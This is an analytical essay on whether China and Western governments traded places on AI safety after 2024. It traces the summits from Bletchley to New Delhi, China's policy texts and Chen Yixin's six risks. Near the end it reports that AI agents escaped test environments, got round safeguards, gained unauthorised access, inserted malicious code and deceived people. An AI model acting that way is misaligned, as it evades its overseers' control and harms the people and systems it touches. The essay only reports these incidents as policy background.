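# Did China and the West Trade Places on AI Safety After 2024?

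## The claim, and how things stood before 2025

The reversal claim is that after 2024 Western governments gave up their emphasis on AI safety and China took it over. Observers began making it after the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Later that year China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Chinese President Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI at a White House summit in September 2026, while President Donald Trump resisted curbs.

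"The West" is a loose term here. The US federal government, the US states, Britain and the European Union took different courses after 2024, so a claim about one of them may not apply to the others.

### Two versions of the claim

In its strong form, the claim is that the two sides swapped roles and China is now the more careful power in both what it says and what it does. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, came close to this in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* (2025). He argued that safety had become a political priority in China while the US rushed ahead in the false belief that Beijing did not care. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that the American shift went beyond rhetoric, since the government renamed its "safety" bodies and came to treat frontier AI as an export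 to promote rather than a shared risk. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) quotes the bluntest version, from an unnamed American policy scholar at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026: "We've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China." But setting the agenda of international meetings does not necessarily make a country's models safer, and the same article judges China's own rules inadequate because they deal mainly with harm to consumers, children and businesses.

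The weak form of the claim is that only public emphasis changed. Within days of the Paris summit, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the "vibes" had shifted. He said the consensus on AI had been different each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to change again in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was innovation and growth. It thought the government backed China's new AI safety association mainly to take part in global discussions. A later Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) found that Chinese diplomacy had pivoted from exporting infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the world's rules and institutions for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat the same activity as a threat in *China's AI Governance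 Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*.

Some of the evidence fits neither version well. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, a summary of New York Times reporting from August 2026, reports that American companies, employees and policymakers were growing more anxious after AI systems hacked computer networks, and that some proposed slowing development. In China, the prevailing view was still that AI is manageable and its benefits outweigh its risks, although research there on the safety of advanced models was increasing. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow, which implies that it had been doing so until then.

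The strong form rests on several separate statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The West led on frontier safety until 2024.
2. Western governments then gave this up.
3. China had not shared the concern before, and took it up.
4. The change shows in conduct as well as in speech.
5. The change will last.

The weak form requires only that Western leaders talked about severe risks less in 2025 than in 2023, and that Chinese leaders talked about them more.

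### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains the most widely signed definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises whenever a developer releases a stronger system. Frontier safety means the work and rules aimed at preventing severe harm from such models.

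The signatories thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" could come from people misusing a model on purpose, or from a model acting in ways its makers did not intend and could not correct. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, warned that terrorists could use AI to make a bioweapon that evades detection or to paralyse critical infrastructure, that military AI could set off a conflict by accident, and that a powerful system could pursue aims its makers never intended. Most everyday AI regulation deals with different matters, such as privacy, biased decisions or unlawful content. Much of the argument over the reversal claim comes from people who treat regulation of these everyday matters and action on catastrophic risks as the same thing.

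### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which left each country free to choose its own. The declaration uses soft verbs throughout, with governments that "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Matt Sheehan (2024) pointed out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories.

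Liz Truss, a former prime minister, criticised her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China to the summit. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. On the first day, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have a right to develop and use the technology, an allusion to American limits on chip exports. Bill Drexel, an analyst of military affairs, suggested to Henshall that Beijing might gain from safety talks whatever it believed about the risks, since they could give its own developers more time. Sheehan thought Chinese officials also had a reason to take part that didn't depend on believing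 in catastrophic risks, because they feared being shut out of global rule-making.

The summit also produced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, study their risks and advise governments, but have no power to regulate. British ministers told the UK Parliament that theirs was the first in the world, and Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* reported that the United States announced a second during the summit. The British government also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to give later summits a common body of evidence.

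A smaller summit followed in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union pledged to set up safety institutes and link them in an international network (Torchio, 2025, *The Paris Summit*). Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada later launched institutes, and the EU gave the role to its new AI Office. China attended but did not join these pledges. But Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of large models, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which firms promised to put safeguards on their models. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and by February 2025 the French company Mistral had still not published the safety framework it had pledged.

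China had no institute of its own in 2024. Sheehan heard rumours throughout that year that prominent figures in Chinese AI were lobbying for one, and he noted that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. In February 2025, China presented an association as its counterpart, which Wildeford described as a consortium of eight existing institutions. He similarly criticised the French and Indian institutes for combining existing organisations without new resources.

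### What China had said by the end of 2024

Two weeks before Bletchley, in October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wants for international rules on AI. It includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". An expert committee under the science ministry had used nearly the same words in a 2021 set of ethical norms. Sheehan took the repetition as a sign that the idea had moved from one ministry's advisers to the top of the party. Chinese leaders had long spoken of AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but he thought that phrase referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

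Chinese scientists had already called for precautions. In 2021 Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that a system able to improve itself without limit would lead to catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI developers.

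The party leadership took up the subject that July at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. The plenum called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and placed the call near passages on disaster relief and biosecurity. Sheehan concluded that the leadership had large threats to public safety in mind, though official commentaries were inconsistent about which ones. By October, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures against loss of human control (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A government-backed committee had also issued version 1.0 of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

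The premise that China did not share the concern before 2025 is therefore wrong, but a weaker version is true. Chinese attention to frontier risk was recent and came mostly from universities, while the country's leading AI companies published little safety research. Officials worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States, and Chinese policy advisers liked to quote an old party phrase meaning that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

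### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California that such talks were needed. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. China sent people from five government ministries and agencies, including its internet regulator and its economic planning commission, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

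The two governments wanted to discuss different things in Geneva. An American official told reporters beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and that nobody should expect a deal, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Chinese delegation surprised the Americans by turning the conversation to US export controls, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*. The public statements differed in a similar way. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, report that Washington complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing of American "restrictions and pressure". Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate that August, thought both governments were paying lip service to dialogue. Sullivan later conceded that the meeting gave no significant results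 but said the two sides did identify critical areas of risk for further work. No second round followed under Biden, and in May 2026 Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still counted Geneva as the only one.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The United States had made such a pledge alone in 2022, but China's military had not, as the analyst Paul Scharre told Keaten (2024) in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar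 language elsewhere and China did not want to be seen breaking with Moscow. The agreement states a principle about one military decision and does not limit how either country builds or tests AI models.

### Did the West lead?

Before 2025, the West clearly led in some respects. Western governments called the summits and paid for the first public testing bodies. Soon after the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Britain and the United States still had the strongest technical expertise on AI security, along with most of the companies trying to build human-level AI. Sheehan (2026) wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that frontier safety research has deep roots in America and is newer in China.

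The West had little binding law on AI safety, however. In September 2024 a columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) contrasted China's regulators with the "stark" absence of federal action in the United States. California's legislature had just passed a bill on severe harm from AI, but the governor then vetoed it. Biden had issued an executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union was the main exception. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, though the duties for the most capable models did not begin to apply until August 2025. Nearly everything else was a promise that governments made to one another at Bletchley or that companies made to governments at Seoul. Wildeford found that most of the company promises lacked detail and set no clear threshold for when a model would be too dangerous to release without safeguards.

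Meanwhile, China had binding rules, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and detailed in the world. The early rules covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required safety evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content. They gave regulators practice in registering and testing models but did little about bioweapons or loss of control. So before 2025 neither side had much law in force against the severe risks that the Bletchley signatories described. The West led in research, testing and diplomacy, and a new government could abandon much of the diplomacy without repealing any laws.

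## What "safety" means in Chinese and Western policy

Officials and commentators use the phrase "AI safety" for at least four different aims:

- Frontier safety, the prevention of severe harm from the most capable models.
- Protection of consumers and children from fraud, invasions of privacy, unfair automated decisions and unsuitable content.
- Control of information for the sake of political stability, for instance through rules on what a model may say about the government.
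- National security against rivals, which covers espionage, sabotage, military advantage and dependence on foreign technology.

Whether the reversal claim holds depends on which meaning of "safety" is used. China began to control the content AI models produce well before 2025. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the country's main regulation on generative AI dates from 2023. It requires providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power. Western governments had no comparable system to give up. They remained interested in national security after 2024, and Britain put the word "security" into the name of its testing institute. Both sides have continued to write rules that protect consumers. They could have traded places on frontier safety, but China's content rules are not evidence that they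 did.

### Anquan and "controllable"

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese writer can shift between the two aims without changing words. Translators into English have to choose one word or print both. The newsletter ChinAI printed both in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its translation of a report by a Chinese government think tank. The report also covers ordinary reliability. In the part the translator read, the only results from the think tank's own safety benchmark concerned hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact. All fifteen models had a hallucination rate above 10 percent.

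English usage is loose too. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, called the terms "fuzzy around the world", though it also argued that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Readers often have to infer the meaning of *anquan* from context, as with the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project had seen no earlier policy document at that level that referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety. The more familiar sense was "content safety", which means keeping people from seeing forbidden material online.

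The word "controllable", which Chinese officials often attach to *anquan*, also has two readings. It can mean that people can correct or stop the machine, or that the state can direct who uses AI and for what. Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, used both in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an essay on "safe and controllable" AI for the party newspaper People's Daily. Zhang listed loss of control among the dangers of AI and called for close monitoring of high-risk systems, with audit trails and a human who can step in. Western safety researchers would recognise these measures. He also wanted better tools for identifying and tracing content, a stronger system for registering algorithms with the state, and entry requirements for high-risk applications. These are mostly about the state's supervision of companies and users. Zhang presented all the measures as parts of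 one system.

Lily Kuo's reporting suggests why a Chinese official might see no need to separate the two readings. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), she wrote that if an AI system went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible. State control would then be how humans kept control of the system. But the plan works only if officials notice the problem in time and can reach the machines the system is running on.

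### "Development and security"

Chinese policy texts usually pair *anquan* with development. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called coordinating the two a major principle of party rule. He noted that the party had also made it a guiding principle of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, now pairs AI development with security in a single sentence. It commits the state to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, and promote the use of AI. In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, written for the newspaper Guangming Daily, the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026) explained that the law treats AI neither as a hazard to contain nor as an industry exempt from regulation. The same revision raised the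 maximum fine for the most serious breaches of cybersecurity duties to 10 million yuan. In September 2026, China's highest court told judges to give development and security equal weight in disputes over AI.

Xi has compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. An official commentary, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), added that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles. Neither the image nor the law settles what an official should do when speed and safety conflict. Chen came closer to an answer in a September 2026 essay, which calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (English translation in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). On that view, development goes ahead but must meet a minimum standard of security.

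### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen published the September essay in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen named six risks, and the Chinese financial website JRJ reproduced his wording in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The table lists the risks in his order and matches each to the four aims.

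| Risk | What Chen describes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Control of information |
| Cyberattack | New models find software flaws quickly and reduce the skill and money an attacker needs | Frontier safety; national security |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies mine Chinese data; Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign AI products | National security; some consumer protection |
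| Technology monopoly | Other countries restrict exports, dominate standards and keep their models closed | National security |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, bias, misuse of personal data and unclear liability for automated decisions | Consumer protection |
| Warfare | Better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking decide who holds the initiative | National security |

This sorting is rough because the "hostile forces" in the first entry may well be foreign, which would make that entry partly a matter of national security. But Chen starts with threats to China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", and most of what follows involves rivalry with other states.

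Only the entry on cyberattacks overlaps much with frontier safety. Chen cited two American models there, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen described a danger from other countries and organisations that have such tools. JRJ's text of the six risks does not mention models escaping their operators' control or helping with biological weapons.

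His remedies follow the same priorities. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen called for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for AI risk monitoring and early warning, more research on computing chips and software, and specific laws on AI research, development and use. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, found that the essay also called for stronger party leadership and tighter governance of online information. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee pointed out that Chen did not propose slowing down. The chip research would help China develop AI faster. The monitoring platform and new laws could in principle serve frontier safety, depending on which risks officials choose to monitor and what duties the laws impose.

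Chen's ministry had already published a list of AI dangers on 16 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The list covered data theft, cyberattack, and economic and military security, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Liu, writing in the South China Morning Post, described an earlier article by Chen in the same regulator's magazine, which warned of cyberattacks, leaks, disinformation and "cognitive warfare" with AI. This continuity suggests that Chinese views did not change suddenly, at least in this ministry. But Chen runs an intelligence service, so he would probably think about spies and enemies first. His essay is weaker evidence of what the science ministry or the top leadership fears most.

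### Three hard cases

Both China and the West have rules for labelling AI-generated content. China requires visible labels as well as hidden ones that help to trace where a picture or recording came from. Zou presented the labels as a defence against fraudsters who clone faces and voices. He also listed foreign counterparts: the EU AI Act's transparency duties, which took effect in August 2026, and laws on political deepfakes in more than 30 US states. All of these protect people from deception. In China the hidden label can also help officials find the source of a political rumour, which is the danger Chen put first. The US state laws also deal with politics, but they protect voters in contested elections, whereas Chen wants to protect one party's rule. Labelling does little about the catastrophic harms that worried the Bletchley signatories, so it gives neither side a lead in frontier safety.

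If a Western government refused to buy AI models it considered ideologically biased, its rule would belong with China's requirement of socialist values under control of information, because both concern what models say about politics. A ban on "ideological bias" is harder to recognise as control of information because its supporters can describe it as a way to make AI trustworthy. The Chinese measures reach much further, since they bind providers and users alike, while a purchasing rule leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. But neither would make a model less useful to someone planning an attack. If a government introduced such a ban and closed its frontier testing programme in the same year, a simple count of its AI rules would not reveal the loss of testing.

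The third case is a government test, carried out for national security, of whether a model can break into computer networks. Western agencies share Chen's worry. Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Chen's essay leaves out China's own offensive operations, although Martin's news outlet has reported on leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. The motive for such a test is rivalry, but the government also learns what any attacker could do with the model, including a criminal or a malfunctioning AI agent. Whether the test contributes to frontier safety depends more on what officials do with the result than on their motive. It does contribute if they use the result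 to make the developer add safeguards or to repair vulnerable systems, but it serves only national security if they keep the result secret to improve their own attacks. Since the same test can serve either purpose, an institute that replaces "safety" with "security" in its name may still be doing the same tests.

### Control against speed

Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. Americans ask how fast frontier models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them, whether a model could escape human oversight, and how much evidence a developer should need before release. The Communist Party wants AI to spread quickly through the Chinese economy, but its immediate worry is that this will weaken its control over information, data and social order.

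Lee supports the argument with Chen's essay and a rough map of the Chinese bureaucracy, which places the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator on the side of control, and the planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed. Lee admits the map is imperfect, because the industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules and the internet regulator supervises the body behind China's AI safety framework. Companies face similar pressures. A Chinese developer usually has more to fear from a model that produces politically sensitive content than from one that crosses a future threshold for dangerous capabilities, since a content violation can damage the business now. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

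The argument explains why Chinese officials can talk constantly about *anquan* and still reject American proposals to slow down. But it relies heavily on public texts, and the party limits what people can publish. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent". The main concerns in official writing may therefore differ from those of Chinese scientists or the public.

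Chinese texts also describe loss of control in terms Western safety researchers would recognise. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day after Chen's essay, lists loss of control as a core risk. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. The summaries were urgent and credible but often left out rivalry with the United States and the party's control.

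In November 2026, some weeks after Lee's article, the party's journal of theory, Qiushi, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) reports the warning and notes that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

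Lee had already acknowledged that people in China work on such concerns, including at the science ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but argued that they have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The Qiushi article weakens that argument somewhat, because the journal is much closer to the party leadership than a laboratory is. However, the article did not call for slower development, and Thibodeau cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

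## The Paris summit and the Western-led forums after it

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in the series Britain had begun at Bletchley Park, and its title no longer included the word "safety". The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to national ambassadors six days before the event, lists an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, an "AI Seoul Summit" in 2024 and an "AI Action Summit" in 2025. The French organisers chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Severe risks from frontier AI fell under trust. French President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France.

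About sixty countries signed the closing statement, including China, India, Germany, Japan and Canada, along with the European Union. The Washington Times (2025) quoted its main aims, which were to reduce digital divides, make AI sustainable for people and the planet, and protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. "Safe" was one of seven adjectives for the AI the signatories wanted, between "ethical" and "secure". In a short passage on safety, they praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the promises companies had made there, and committed to keep working on transparency and the integrity of information. The passage did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

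### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The law firm Mintz summarised his four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI, and see that workers benefit.

He argued against regulating AI because he expected it to transform the economy, health care and national security, and thought that restricting it now would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He also thought restrictions would favour the companies that already dominate the market. He argued that when a large established firm asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the firm. "The AI future is not going to be won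 by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He thought progress would come from building power plants and chip factories.

Vance also objected to reports that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said the United States would not accept it. He asked Europeans to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation" and warned them against working with America's adversaries, as Shivaram (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR. In that warning, he described authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and sell cheap, subsidised technology abroad, but he did not name China.

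Vance said that governments should concentrate on the opportunity, though not all concerns about safety would be abandoned. He did not argue that the risks discussed at Bletchley were unreal. The speech is good evidence that the new administration had changed its priorities and opposed foreign rules on American companies, but weaker evidence about what American agencies would do at home, where they could test models for dangerous abilities without any new regulation.

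Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote *Emergency blog post* at the airport in Paris. He found several of the main themes roughly what people had expected, including the warnings about overregulation and the commitment to American leadership. Others concerned with frontier safety were more upset by the summit as a whole. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio both called it a missed opportunity.

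Supporters of the speech also thought the agenda had moved, and were glad. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the tone of the earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding" in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* and said the American government now wanted no part in efforts to slow AI development. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

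### What a refusal to sign shows

The British government gave different reasons for refusing. A spokesperson said it agreed with much of the statement but found that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate texts in Paris on cybersecurity and on AI's environmental impact. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, though not everyone believed this. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe and trustworthy AI at risk. But if the official explanation is even partly true, Britain refused because the text was too weak on some of the subjects that had mattered at Bletchley, which would be close to the opposite of a retreat from safety.

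The refusal to sign had little practical effect because EU officials had classed the statement as a non-binding instrument. A government could sign it without testing a model or passing a law, and staying out released nobody from an existing duty. China's signature committed it to broad aims about access and inclusion that Chinese diplomats had long supported, but to nothing specific about the most capable models. The list of signatories therefore can't show which governments were reducing severe risks.

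The better argument that the West retreated rests on the summit's agenda. At Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, so Paris was the obvious place for governments to ask which companies had done so and whether the frameworks were any good. In their statement, the leaders only noted the promises. Without binding law, summits were one of the few ways governments could put pressure on developers, so changing the subject reduced that pressure even though no rule changed. France was partly responsible, since its organisers had set the programme before Vance spoke. The European Commission dropped a planned law on AI liability in the same week.

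An NPR presenter introduced Shivaram's report by saying the summit series was "becoming less and less about safety". That was a fair description in February 2025, and it supports the weak form of the reversal claim as it applies to Western leaders.

### New Delhi

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States and Britain signed the declaration. ThePrint (2026) lists them among the signatories with China, Russia, France, Japan and the European Union. The more exact count of signatories is 86 countries and two international organisations, though many headlines, including Bhavsar's (2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*), gave it as 88 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.

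The signatories said even less about severe risk than those in Paris. Six of the declaration's seven "pillars" concern matters such as access to computing resources, economic growth, science and skills. The seventh, "secure and trusted AI", describes such AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and relies on voluntary measures by industry. The declaration contains nothing about biological weapons or loss of control. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which officials circulated shortly before the summit, opens with the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. For India and many poorer countries, access to the technology was a more pressing problem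 than severe risk.

The companies' promises changed too. In Seoul, developers had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In New Delhi, several of the same firms agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. MeriTalk, an American news site that covers government technology, described a "notable evolution in tone and priorities" since Bletchley.

The United States could sign the New Delhi declaration because it required so little of its signatories. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration about a year earlier, and its position had not visibly changed since.

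### The scientific report and the network of institutes

Two projects from the Bletchley summit continued separately from the summits' closing statements. One was the scientific report that Britain had asked Bengio to lead. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Ninety-six experts contributed. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The experts divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They classed loss of control as a malfunction and recorded how far they disagreed about its likelihood. The Paris summit's statement hardly used the report's evidence on severe risks.

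A second edition followed in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Time magazine reported that China, Britain and the EU backed it, while the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to. This is one of the clearer cases in which China and the United States moved in opposite directions. However, the document recommends no policies, and many researchers at American institutions still worked on it.

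The other was the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" here as well, but they continued their joint tests, including tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The United States remained a member, and China did not join.

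The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, moved away from AI safety as the summits had, but returned to it sooner. Its leaders' statement on AI in June 2025, "AI for Prosperity", dealt mostly with business adoption and energy. By autumn 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was citing the G7 as a forum where governments were discussing AI security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), she referred to cases that summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

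### The Finland-Norway initiative

The same incidents were behind a statement that the leaders of Finland and Norway issued on 21 September 2026. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories wrote that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They made three requests:

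1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region obtain trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

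The last request went well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration, although it used the cautious verb "explore" and the call gave no budget, legal basis or timetable for the institution. The signatories also could not impose the testing in the first request on companies based in America or China.

By the next day, the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. About thirty countries had signed by early November, according to the Slovak agency report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

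Washington opposed the idea openly. Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He also called existential risk from AI a "hoax", which went further than anything Vance said in Paris. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Americans objected to international regulation because they wanted to protect innovation. She replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and promised that the EU would keep seeking an agreement.

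These events are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the reversal claim. Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission were asking for mandatory tests and an international body less than two years after Western governments had supposedly given up on safety. China had its own proposed organisation in Shanghai to promote, so it may have stayed out more because of who would run such a body than because of its view of the risks, but it did not endorse the most demanding proposal then on offer.

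### Paris again

On 9 November 2026 Macron held a second meeting on AI in Paris, with about fifty participants, most of them by video. It produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, particularly for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results, share information on serious incidents, and give whistleblowers a confidential channel. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. None of these subjects appeared in the statement that Macron's government steered through in February 2025.

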